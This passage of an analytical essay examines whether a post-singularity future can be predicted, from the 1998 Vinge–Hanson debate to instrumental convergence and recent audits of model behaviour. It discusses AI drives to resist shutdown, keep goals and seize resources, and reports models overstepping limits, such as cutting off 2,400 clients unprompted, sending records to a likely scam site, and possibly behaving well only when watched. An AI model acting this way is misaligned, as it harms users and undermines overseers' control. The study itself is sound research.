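Hanson also denied that knowledge applies only to particular years. He thought the best experts on banking already knew things that would help to forecast banking after the singularity, and that the same was true of people who understood art. Clemmensen replied that a lone superintelligence would have no use for banks, and that there was no reason to think people would understand its art, since human art is so different from art as chimpanzees understand it. Hanson answered that "qualitatively different" does not imply "incomprehensible". Leitl said that if banking and art disappear,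 the people to listen to would be ecologists who study food webs or researchers who build artificial life, though even their forecasts would be totally unreliable. But if an ecologist's opinion about that world is worth more than a banker's, some present knowledge must apply to it.

Hanson concluded from this that there is "no cliff beyond which we know *nothing*". He thought people in 1998 knew more about 2098 than people in 1898 had, and would probably know even more in ten years. He saw nothing like the horizon on Earth, where the planet's curve suddenly cuts off the view.

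This last step has a gap, because Hanson compared forecasts of the same year made at different times, whereas the dispute is about forecasts of different years made at the same time. Somebody in 1998 could have known a lot about 2010 and very little about 2098, with a steep drop at the singularity in between, and still have known slightly more about 2098 than an ancestor did. Steady learning is therefore compatible with a steep drop in foresight, though not with a drop to nothing. Clemmensen came close to denying that people had learned anything, asserting that their only relevant discovery since 1898 was that a singularity was highly probable. But even that is information about 2098, since it makes a world of superhuman minds more likely than the ancestor would have guessed.

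### How thick the fog might be

In his September comment, Hanson conceded much to Vinge. He expected a wider variety of minds within the next century, including uploads who ran faster than people and altered themselves, and he allowed that these possibilities "may somewhat thicken the fog". He didn't say how much thicker, which matters a lot to whether prediction fails suddenly or gradually.

Uniform fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light with every metre. If it removes half every ten metres, less than a thousandth is left after a hundred, so a driver would see no edge anywhere but also couldn't see a car a hundred metres ahead. Similarly, if forecasters lose half of what they know with each further decade, they can say almost nothing about the world a century from now, and someone planning that far ahead would be no better off than if prediction failed suddenly. Hanson's argument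 that there is no edge therefore doesn't establish how far ahead people can usefully predict.

Hanson gave reasons to doubt that prediction would fail suddenly. He argued against the intelligence explosion that Vinge expected, on the grounds that the easiest improvements tend to come first. Students get better at learning as they learn, but teachers start with the most valuable ideas, and the returns to further schooling eventually fall. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers more productive for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because the design problems had become harder too. Hanson thought that smarter or faster minds would cut the cost of some kinds of production once, raising world output without necessarily making it grow faster afterwards.

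In all of these examples, people still do much of the work. A chip designer with better software still has to think, sleep and talk to colleagues, which may limit the pace. The examples are good evidence that better tools alone do not cause runaway growth, but weaker evidence about what will happen once machines do the designing.

### Where Vinge and Hanson ended up

Vinge noticed that the commenters of 1998 mostly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas most critics in earlier conversations had doubted that machines could ever equal human minds. His intuition still favoured the strong version of his claim, but he wrote that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find "a more level-headed view of superhumanity", similar to Hanson's, more and more plausible.

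Conscious thought is probably a small share of human thinking. Vinge suggested that a superhuman mind could be built the same way, with a conscious part no deeper than a person's and a far larger and more complicated unconscious. It would seem like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition, which he called "fairly imaginable". If he was right, a forecaster might understand what such a mind was trying to do without being able to follow how it got its ideas. He also wrote that if the takeoff was soft, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death.

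Hanson told the list he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. He found it hard to object to the milder "qualitatively less understandable", and he granted that future minds might think in radically different ways. The central issue for Hanson was now timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants could become very hard for us to imagine if they kept improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge thought this might happen within a few years of the first superhuman minds, and Hanson wanted to know why.

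Vinge argued that machines running faster simulations would speed up adaptation, as human imagination had done before them. Hanson objected in a list discussion, selected posts from which are collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He argued that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become much faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that computers might need to pass a threshold before they made a difference, and that the world's total computing power might still be too small. Hanson allowed that if progress depended on total computing power, the economy might come to double about every two years, but he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

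On 16 September Vinge ranked the possibilities by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought a very hard takeoff most likely, followed by no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software systems. He did not address Hanson's objections about growth, and Hanson gave up. Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans, and that Vinge had separate opinions about how soon and how fast, which he would not defend.

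Vinge and Hanson had come closer together than their images suggest, but they still differed. Vinge's wording allows a forecaster's uncertainty to jump when superhuman minds arrive, as long as it stays below the maximum, while Hanson's fog has no jump. Neither offered a way to tell a jump from a steep slope. Vinge's 2008 interview with Orban shows that he did not keep moving towards Hanson's view.

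### Horizons that belong to observers

Other Extropians accepted that there was a boundary but thought it was a limit on what an observer could foresee, not a feature of history. Bostrom objected in 1997 that a singularity defined by failed prediction is relative to the observer. He later proposed keeping "singularity" for the explosion of technology and intelligence, whether or not anybody could foresee its result, and calling the limit of prediction "the horizon". He hoped the new name would also make people less likely to stop thinking about what lay beyond that limit.

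In his comment for Hanson's discussion, Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer, has many possible points of entry and always stays out of reach. He also thought observers at the same date might have very different horizons. People without enhancements would fall further behind events, while large research organisations might model the whole system better than anyone had before. If so, a few institutions could get better at prediction while most people got worse at it.

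Mike Lorrey went further and claimed that the singularity will always be in the future. He reasoned that change speeds up as people approach it, which brings the horizon nearer, but that their intelligence also grows, which lets them see further. In his view, people at every stage would call themselves human and apply "superhuman" to whatever came next. Another list member, den Otter, objected that if the singularity means the emergence of superintelligence, it will be a real event at a fixed date, perhaps thirty years away. He added that people with very different technology still belong to one species, whereas a superintelligence would be like an alien form of life.

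Lorrey's conclusion holds only if foresight grows fast enough to keep the horizon ahead. Suppose someone can see thirty years ahead, and this range shrinks by six months every year. The horizon still moves forward, but only by six months a year, so after sixty years the person can't see ahead at all. Leitl's "shrinking window of predictability" describes this kind of case. Whether the horizon stays ahead therefore depends on how quickly foresight changes, which may differ between people who enhance their minds and people who don't.

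Vinge answered the proposal to speak of a "horizon" on 19 September. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would properly see the singularity as a horizon, and that the word has the advantage of implying continuous change. But he kept his own term for two reasons. "Horizon" suggested to him past technological changes, which human minds were flexible enough to absorb, while he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human being. It also suggests that the person who arrives is the same one who set out. Vinge doubted this, and compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. One could say that somebody has enhanced the embryo, but the result is so different that it seems odd to say the embryo saw further and further ahead. He also thought that if the parts of a distributed computer system became as clever as people, and kept merging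 and splitting, the idea of a lasting self might not apply to them.

This is a good answer to Lorrey, whose horizon recedes only for an observer who survives. It is weaker against Hanson, who asked what people can forecast from their current position, whether or not they live to see the result. An embryo cannot predict the child, but a midwife can, because she has seen many births. Nobody had seen a singularity, so people in 1998 lacked the midwife's experience, but unlike an embryo they could at least reason about minds in general.

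Kevin Kelly gave the moving horizon its best-known form in his 2006 Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He was criticizing the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had used charts of exponential growth to predict a singularity around the 2040s. On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve seems to shoot upwards near its right-hand end. Extending the chart by ten years flattens the stretch that looked vertical and makes a new vertical stretch appear at the new end. Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kelly called it "a traveling mirage". When he reposted the essay twenty years later, he added a note that a technological singularity will always appear to be about to happen.

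Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He said his metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, not to infinity, and that seeing past the horizon is difficult but not impossible because people can infer what lies inside. This view is fairly close to Hanson's, though critics often treat Kurzweil as the chief prophet of a sudden break. Kurzweil still held that part of a smooth curve can be special. When the early Arpanet grew from 10,000 to 20,000 connected computers in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million to 20 million, and the consequences were far greater even though the curve had the same shape.

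Kelly was right that an exponential curve has no special date, because it multiplies by the same factor over any interval of the same length. But some other curves do have one. On the curve 1/(T − t), each doubling takes half of the time that remains, and observers at every point would calculate the same date T. Kelly's argument also doesn't refute Vinge's, because greater minds would arrive on some date whatever the curve looked like.

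Kelly also believed in a real change that Hanson's fog does not include, a new level of organisation that people would recognise only after it had arrived. His example was language, which our ancestors must have acquired so gradually that nobody could have announced that they were now talking. But his account is about whether people notice a change as it happens, which is separate from whether they could have predicted it.

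### *The Age of Em* as a test

Hanson's image of the fog is older than his dispute with Vinge. He first used it in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an article in *Extropy* magazine, to introduce an exception. He wrote that the future usually fades into "a fog of possibilities" because so much else may change before any given technology arrives. But he thought uploads would have such clear consequences that they were like a sight on the horizon, easier to make out than the ground in between. So he did not think that foresight always declines steadily with distance, or that a sudden change must be hard to see past.

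To make an upload, engineers would identify the small units of a person's brain and the connections between them, model how each unit responds to its neighbours, and run the combined model on a computer. They would not need to understand how the brain thinks, just as programmers can move software to a new machine without understanding how the software works, provided they know the language it is written in.

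Hanson then applied ordinary economics. An upload who works as a contract lawyer, and has no strong feelings about being one of many, can take out a loan to make a copy of herself. The copy can repay the loan from its wages as long as what remains makes life worth living. If that is acceptable to her, she will go on making copies until wages for contract lawyers fall to the lowest level she will accept. A few such uploads are enough to lower wages for everyone in the trade, including the uploads and people who refuse to copy themselves. Hanson also used physics to work out that an upload whose brain ran 260 times faster than ours might want a body about 260 times smaller, roughly seven millimetres tall, so that it could keep up.

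Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which grew out of this scenario, describes a world that runs on emulated minds, or "ems", in which the economy may double every few weeks. According to its publicity, the book uses standard theories from physics, computer science and economics to prove wrong those who say we can't know the future. Andy Fitch, who interviewed Hanson for *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, noted that Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. Such low odds are compatible with a book that is mostly right as well as one that is wrong about almost everything. If a book made a hundred independent claims, each with a 93 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 0.07 percent, although the author could expect 93 to be right.

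The economist Bryan Caplan was more skeptical. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes him as saying that he usually greets Hanson's research with disbelief and then thinks about it for years. On Econlib (2016), Caplan granted the technology but complained that Hanson's reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous". That two economists can disagree this much from the same premise suggests that standard theories help with prediction less than Hanson hoped.

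Hanson's premise that emulations would come before other forms of human-level AI also looks less plausible now. In a talk about the book, he said he had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in their field how far it had come in that time. They typically told him 5 to 10 percent of the way to human abilities, without noticeable acceleration, which implies that the whole process would take two to four centuries. AI has since advanced far faster than that, while nobody has emulated a human brain. Even if Hanson's claims about ems are all sound, the world they describe may never exist.

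Defenders of Vinge's boundary raise a different objection, that ems are copies of human beings. Vinge had already remarked in September 1998 that the most conservative form of uploading gives only weak superhumanity, because the uploads "would not become much greater within themselves". If so, *The Age of Em* describes a strange world that still falls short of the boundary, and we would learn nothing from its success or failure about what lies beyond.

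This objection is fair for some of Hanson's forecasts but not others. His predictions about whom ems will love or how they will spend their evenings depend on ems having human natures. The argument about the lawyer's wages requires only that workers be cheap to copy and that a few of them, or a few owners, be willing to keep making copies until it stops being profitable. That could apply equally to machines with nothing human about them.

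The human part of the forecast might not last long either. Hanson assumed that people would learn to copy brains well before they learned to redesign them. But uploads thinking at 260 times human speed could do 260 years of thinking about their own brains in one calendar year. If that were enough to work out how to build new kinds of minds, the world Hanson described might end within a few years of its start.

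## The case that the outline of the future stays predictable

Hanson tried to describe a world of uploads in detail, down to the height of its inhabitants. Bostrom, in his 1998 comment on Vinge, looked for forecasts about the largest features of the future and its final state. He was "not at all sure" that prediction would fail even if technology advanced extremely fast and somebody created a superintelligence. Similarly, nobody can follow the individual molecules in a cup of hot coffee, but anybody can predict that it will cool to room temperature, and this is easier to predict than any step on the way.

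### Expansion and competition

Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would start to colonise space, and that the colonised region would grow as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) had already described the method. A von Neumann probe is a machine that lands somewhere, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them on, so colonisation takes few resources for whoever can build one. At a tenth of the speed of light, Bostrom's example, the wave would cross the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in about a million years if the probes lost little time at each stop. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the galaxy's age.

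Astronomy therefore bears on Bostrom's forecast that superintelligences would expand through space. If many older civilisations had created superintelligences that expanded, at least one wave of expansion should have reached us. Bostrom thought we would notice it, and nobody has seen one. His forecast could still be right if civilisations are rare or destroy themselves early. But if many have reached superintelligence, most must have stayed at home, and the forecast is wrong. Vinge had suggested that such civilisations exist but are too weird for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed because he expected them to expand, and a civilisation that took over one star system after another would be conspicuous however strange its thoughts were.

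The prediction of a colonisation wave also shows how coarse an outline can be, since it covers the galaxy over a million years but leaves open whether any humans will be alive during that time.

Bostrom's other example applies only if several independent superintelligences compete, which he suspected might not happen. If they did compete, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro later gave a reason in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He imagined somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will keep paying to travel between the three cities and end each round trip with less money. Competitors have an incentive to find and exploit such flaws, so minds that last in a competitive world should have few that lose them much. A forecaster can therefore expect their preferences to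 be consistent without knowing what they prefer.

### The track hypothesis

More ambitiously, Bostrom suggested that forecasters might predict the future "in much greater detail" from the values of the people who create the first superintelligence. Those people can influence what values it has, or may themselves become the superintelligence. He argued that it would not change its most fundamental values, because the idea that a sufficiently clever being will rebel and choose a worthier purpose is at most true of human psychology. Its technology would then give it great power to make the world conform to those values. So a forecaster should ask which values many of the most influential people are likely to hold around the time it is created.

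Each plausible set of values defines an end state, or attractor, in which the world contains as much as possible of what is valuable by that standard. Bostrom expected matter throughout the colonised region to take on that arrangement gradually, or perhaps very quickly. Under this view, which he called the track hypothesis, the future has a limited number of tracks, and once events are on one, they follow it to its end.

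If eight sets of values were plausible and equally likely to win, a forecaster's uncertainty about the end state would be log₂ 8, or three bits, however many histories could lead there. Similarly, small differences decide which side of a watershed a raindrop lands on, but every drop ends up in one of two seas. Unlike the uncertainty in Hanson's fog, this uncertainty would not grow as the forecast reached further ahead. It would all come from the years in which one set of values wins, so a forecast for ten thousand years after the singularity could be better than one for the first month.

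Bostrom set two limits on what a forecaster would gain from knowing posthumans' values. First, it might be hard to compute which physical structure contains the most of a given value, such as what the universe would have to look like to maximise total pleasure. Second, even somebody who knew the answer might be unable to imagine living there or what its extreme pleasures would feel like. In this sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Bostrom thought people might still usefully predict much of what posthumans do and how they think, much as someone who knows a chess master's aim can predict the win without predicting the moves.

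The difficulty of computing the structure is serious because a forecast could leave out what people living today most want to know. A forecaster who knows that the world will contain as much pleasure as possible still does not know whether the most efficient way to produce pleasure involves human bodies, or anything that remembers having been human.

The hypothesis also works best if one set of values wins outright. If several powers share the colonised region, they may divide it or compromise. Any two sets of values could split the available matter in any proportion, so the short list of end states becomes a continuous range. Forecasts would then depend more on Bostrom's first kind of prediction, about competing agents.

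His largest assumption is that the creators succeed in giving the superintelligence the values they intend. He acknowledged that it might acquire other values by accident, but wrote that this "presupposes that a serious mistake is made". He thought odd end states were unlikely without such a mistake. A superintelligence could in principle exist only to turn the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build it.

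Suppose a forecaster gives each of eight plausible end states a probability of 12.5 percent, then decides that there is a 40 percent chance of a serious mistake. Each probability falls to 7.5 percent, and the other 40 percent goes to end states that nobody has listed, such as a world full of park benches. The world would still settle into one lasting course, but knowing about the creators would no longer help predict which one.

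### Limits that apply to any mind

Nielsen's argument does not depend on anybody's values. Whatever a superintelligence wants, it has to obey physical laws, and he thought people could learn a great deal about what those laws exclude.

His best-known example is that no signal can travel faster than light. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity implies that observers in relative motion can disagree about the time between two events. If one observer measures a time Δt and a distance Δx between them, another moving at speed v measures Δt′ = γ(Δt − vΔx/c²), where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). If a message could travel ten light years in one year, Δt′ would be about −4.6 years for an observer moving in the same direction at half the speed of light, so for that observer the message would arrive before it was sent. By combining two such messages, people could get an answer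 before asking the question. Nobody has observed this, and physicists have other reasons to think it impossible.

Because no signal can travel faster than light, the two ends of a mind as wide as the galaxy would need at least about 200,000 years to exchange a question and an answer. Its parts would have to make most decisions separately, and might in time become different minds. This gives some reason to doubt that one undivided superintelligence could govern everything it colonised from moment to moment.

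Nielsen's other example is that quantum mechanics rules out a machine that can copy any unknown quantum state. The simplest quantum system has two basic states, 0 and 1, and can also be in a combination such as (0 + 1)/√2. Suppose a machine turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum processes act separately on each part of a combination, so the machine must turn (0 + 1)/√2 into (00 + 11)/√2. Two true copies would be (00 + 01 + 10 + 11)/2, which is a different state, so the machine fails. Two groups found this result in 1982, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen argued that even a complete theory of physics might leave many limits for people to discover, so forecasters could keep learning without any new physics.

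Some limits come from computer science. The Succinct Circuit Value problem is to work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Theorists have proved that, in the hardest cases, the work an ordinary computer must do grows exponentially with the length of the description. A cleverer mind might find shortcuts for many circuits, but none that works for all of them.

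Nielsen admitted that constraints of this kind are "arguably not so interesting". He was not sure that people could say much about how political or economic institutions would evolve, since that is hard to forecast even in a familiar society. Limits also tend to allow a wide range of outcomes. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that the whole universe could support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, and a one-kilogram computer up to 10⁴². The second figure is ten thousand trillion times his estimate for all human brains together. A future civilisation could fall anywhere below these limits, so the maximum is a poor guide to what will happen.

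In the same epilogue, Kurzweil responded to the comparison between the singularity and an event horizon. He granted that people will find it hard to see past the singularity, and asked how brains limited to 10¹⁹ calculations per second could imagine the thoughts of a civilisation that in 2099 might perform 10⁶⁰. But physicists have drawn conclusions about the inside of black holes without visiting one. Kurzweil also reported the view that Hawking radiation, the faint glow physicists expect black holes to give off, carries coded information about what is inside. He concluded that human thinking is powerful enough for "meaningful insights" into what follows the singularity.

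The better part of this reply is its comparison with physicists' reasoning. Physicists trust their account of a black hole's interior because they have tested the same theory outside it, and a forecaster could likewise rely on physics or on economic principles that have worked in many settings. Hawking radiation is a poor comparison, because it reaches an observer who waits outside after the black hole has formed, while nothing travels back to 2005 from a later civilisation. Kurzweil's readers had to rely entirely on inference, and they had no theory of minds as well tested as general relativity.

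### What almost any goal would require

If a mistake can give a superintelligence almost any values, forecasters need predictions that hold for almost any values. Omohundro (2008) offered such predictions in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

In a talk on the paper, Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win games. He said it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot can't win games if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to take over other machines. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because its future self would stop trying to win if somebody replaced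 that goal with another.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to an agent's drive to protect its goals. An agent might have the goal of having a different goal. It might delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. It might also give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking. He thought the first two unlikely in practice.

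Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this idea into a general account of prediction. He began with the orthogonality thesis, which seems to make prediction harder. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He now thought simple goals like this would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values, so the strange end states he had found hard to motivate in 1998 had become a serious possibility.

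Bostrom then listed three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives anyway. If its designers can give it a particular goal that lasts, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. If somebody makes it by copying a human brain, it may inherit human motives, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. And if one knows almost nothing about its final goals, one can still consider which intermediate aims would serve nearly any final goal, an approach based on what Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis. The track hypothesis relies on design and *The Age of Em* on inheritance. Only the third method still works if the superintelligence's makers have made a serious mistake.

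Bostrom named five such aims: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He also used them to make a better argument for the colonisation wave. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use matter from other stars to build computers that plan for the planet and defences that protect it. Sending one self-copying probe would take so few resources that even slight benefits would justify it. He also thought this way of predicting was more useful for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to see what would help them. If so, greater intelligence would remove one source of uncertainty while adding others.

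He qualified all this. A superintelligence that starts late may find that others have already taken the resources, and he did not think anybody fully understood how the possible presence of powerful rivals would change its reasons for acting. An agent with good advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Most importantly, we can predict a superintelligence's aims without being able to predict its actions, since it could think of plans that never occur to us, perhaps using physics that nobody has discovered.

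### How much follows from rationality

Philosophers have since questioned whether this third route lets us predict as much as Bostrom thought. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pointed out that Bostrom infers what agents will do from what would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict that a superintelligence will disempower humanity, one has to show that it wants power so much, and minds the consequences so little, that it would do so.

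Some researchers have tried to fill the gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem in 2021, which Thorstad examined. They measured the power of a situation by the best result an agent could achieve from there, averaged over all the goals it might have. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down for ever or enter a room with three places where it could stay for ever. If the four outcomes get random values, the best one is in the room three times out of four, so most goals give a patient agent a reason not to shut down. More generally, when one choice leads to a copy of everything another choice offers, plus more, at least as many ways of shuffling values among outcomes favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

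Thorstad's reply was to replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a sealed network of many harmless states where the agent does nothing but, say, count sheep. In the simplified case, Dreamland has 97 states and the room has three, so Dreamland would be the best choice for an agent with random values 97 times in 100. If the counting argument is sound, engineers could make most dangerous agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a clever agent would regard all 97 states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will choose, including whether it will shut down. Nielsen's definition of "predictable" had the same weakness.

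Other work partly supports convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rationality biases them towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their current desires. But a bias can be slight. Raising the probability of a choice from 50 to 55 percent removes less than a hundredth of the one bit of uncertainty at even odds. Gallow also argued that getting rid of humanity might reduce a superintelligence's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

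Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thought it might have limited predictive value. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A politician might get more from votes and a mine owner from land. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that controls nearly everything can get both votes and land. It therefore applies better to superintelligence than to present AI systems, but only if the superintelligence has no equal.

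Whether goals last is also disputed, and this matters to the track hypothesis. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argued that an agent does not act irrationally just by abandoning a goal. The relevant kind of irrationality is failing to take the necessary means to a goal one has, and after the change the agent no longer has the old goal. Someone who gives up the piano is not making a mistake by failing to practise. Bostrom could answer that the agent chooses whether to change while it still has the old goal, and can see that changing would make achieving it less likely. Gallow's result partly supports him, but a tendency to keep goals is weaker than the certainty Bostrom expressed in 1998.

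Sharadin (2024) was more dismissive. The argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and he considered two and concluded that either one weakens the case for catastrophe. Some defenders have tried to avoid questions about agents altogether. In a passage that *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* quotes and disputes, Rob Bensinger argued that the danger lies in the plans. Carrying out a randomly chosen plan that would succeed at something superhumanly ambitious, such as emulating a brain, would very probably kill everybody. But no developer will choose plans at random, or an AI's values. A real system's behavior depends on how its developers trained it and whether the training gave it the values they wanted.

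### Whether trained models acquire the intended values

Engineers train a modern AI model on examples and rewards rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and two kinds of mistake are common. A reward may fail to capture what its designers wanted. For example, one system whose task was to leave no visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent does well in training but has learned the wrong objective, which it pursues competently in new surroundings. Thorstad described an agent that had learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

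Thorstad thought that such cases came mostly from very simple systems, and that language models understand too much about morality to make such dramatic errors. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But a good answer to a question is weak evidence about what a model will do when it has a task to finish and the means to do harm.

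Some recent studies test models' conduct more directly. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their models should behave, so outsiders can see what the makers intended. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda divided Anthropic's document, which the company calls a constitution, into 205 testable statements, and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. For each statement, an AI auditor tried to make a model break the rule in conversations of up to 30 turns. A further review checked the suspicious cases.

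Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 broke the constitution in 15.0 percent of conversations, while the later Sonnet 4.6 broke it in 2.0 percent, or four conversations out of 205. The rate of violations of OpenAI's document fell from 11.7 percent for GPT-4o to 3.6 percent for GPT-5.2. Other companies' models broke Anthropic's constitution much more often than the newest Claude models did, at 12.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 15.0 percent for GPT-5.2. So a forecaster who had read the constitution would have learned something about Claude in particular, beyond the tendency of recent models to behave well. This supports Bostrom's claim that one can predict an agent from its designers' intentions.

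Jakkli and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from training on these documents, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they were being tested. The last possibility matters most for a superintelligence, because an agent that behaves well only when observed would pass the audit with the wrong values. The audit also found cases where understanding did not lead to good conduct. GPT-5's reasoning included the possibility that a web address belonged to scammers, but the model sent medical records there because the user insisted.

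Many of the remaining failures came from conflicts within the documents. In a test where it monitored a computer network, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed unusual activity at 2:47 a.m., got no reply from its human colleagues for about three minutes, and cut off 2,400 clients. The activity was a routine backup. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should prevent harm but also avoid drastic action on its own initiative. The researchers suspected that such failures came more from the instructions than from the training. Bostrom's "serious mistake" could therefore happen even if training worked perfectly, because the creators might have written down something other than what they wanted.

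*SpecEval* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives less comforting figures. It tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents, with each company's own model as the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best average score, 84 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent. These models are older than the best ones in the audit, and a company's model may share the blind spots of the model it is judging.

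*Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) found that all 16 models tested took actions that their own makers' usage policies forbid. The rate ranged from 2 percent of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 percent for Grok 4.3, and nine models broke the policies in most runs. A usage policy mainly tells customers what they may do, so a model that helps a customer break it may be following instructions, which its makers also wanted. Even so, a forecaster who assumed that these models would act within their makers' rules would have been wrong about most of them most of the time.

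Mistakes in training may be partly predictable. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly on a broad range of subjects. This looks like the kind of accident that would put an AI on a path nobody had foreseen. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an attempt to forecast how far the bad behavior spreads. Before the bad training, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity on each test question and measured its distance from the average activity on the training questions. After the training, the model gave less malicious answers to questions that had been further from that average. The correlation was strong in all twelve settings they tried.

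Researchers could therefore estimate beforehand where the unintended bad behaviour would appear. But the method requires known bad examples and a model whose internals the researchers can measure. Developers who do not notice that their examples are flawed would have no reason to run the test.

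## Whether a lesser mind can predict a greater one

Bostrom, Omohundro and Hanson all reasoned about minds far more capable than their own. Two arguments for the boundary imply that such reasoning is futile. The first is that superhuman minds will be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. The second is that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would have to be a superintelligence already.

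### People, goldfish and insects

Hanson's 1998 comment quotes Vinge's phrase for the lesser mind, "permanently clueless". A goldfish can live in a house for years, see its owners every day and learn when food arrives, but it will have no idea what a job or a mortgage is, and more watching would not help. If people are to superhuman minds as goldfish are to people, research done before the singularity cannot help them either, which is what the strict event horizon thesis requires.

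Hal Finney thought the comparison with goldfish was less gloomy than it looked. In a post that opens the collection by Finney and colleagues, he considered insects, which are even further from us. An insect probably understands nothing, so its failure to understand people proves little. For a fairer comparison, Finney used the model of the world that evolution has built into insects' behaviour. This model lets a butterfly find flowers, avoid predators and tell when it needs to rest. The question is then whether it predicts people well enough for the butterfly's purposes. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, and some of the people who approach them do want to catch them. Lice, ants and cockroaches have done well out of living with people, often at our expense.

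Finney concluded that people might predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts. He suggested Hanson's reasoning from selection as a possible example. The butterfly's instinct is probably older than the human species, and it works on us because we resemble other large animals in the one way that matters to a butterfly. Selection might likewise apply to posthumans because they resemble other things that copy themselves.

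However, Finney's examples were all insects that had survived. In the 1870s, swarms of Rocky Mountain locusts covered large parts of the American West. By the early twentieth century the species had vanished, probably because settlers had ploughed up the valleys where it bred. A locust modelled the world well enough to escape a farmer, but its model did not include ploughing. So people might predict a fair amount about posthumans and still miss whatever determines whether people survive.

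### Which gap matters

Hanson thought that a mind's ability to understand other minds depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds in general. He did not think that every creature is baffled by those somewhat smarter than itself. Goldfish fail to understand us, he argued, mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, and they don't understand dogs or other goldfish either.

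Hanson thought the important step in evolution came when our ancestors acquired general language. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, but no way to say that yesterday's leopard is asleep. A human language can express that and an unlimited number of other things. Theorists of logic and computing draw a similarly sharp line between restricted systems and general ones. People are already on the general side of the line, so a superhuman mind could be much more capable than ours without another gap of the same kind between us. Hanson allowed that understanding the most competitive new minds might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop them or have them explained. He pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

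Damien Sullivan based a similar argument on computer science. A universal computer can carry out any procedure that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Sullivan thought many people could act as universal computers by following rules step by step. If so, a superhuman mind would differ from a human one in speed and memory, as a new computer differs from an old one. He compared a difference in kind to the difference between a computer and a wristwatch, and thought it was a matter of faith to believe that minds above ours differ from us in that way. He proposed that all undamaged human beings and other sentient creatures "share the same area of comprehensibility".

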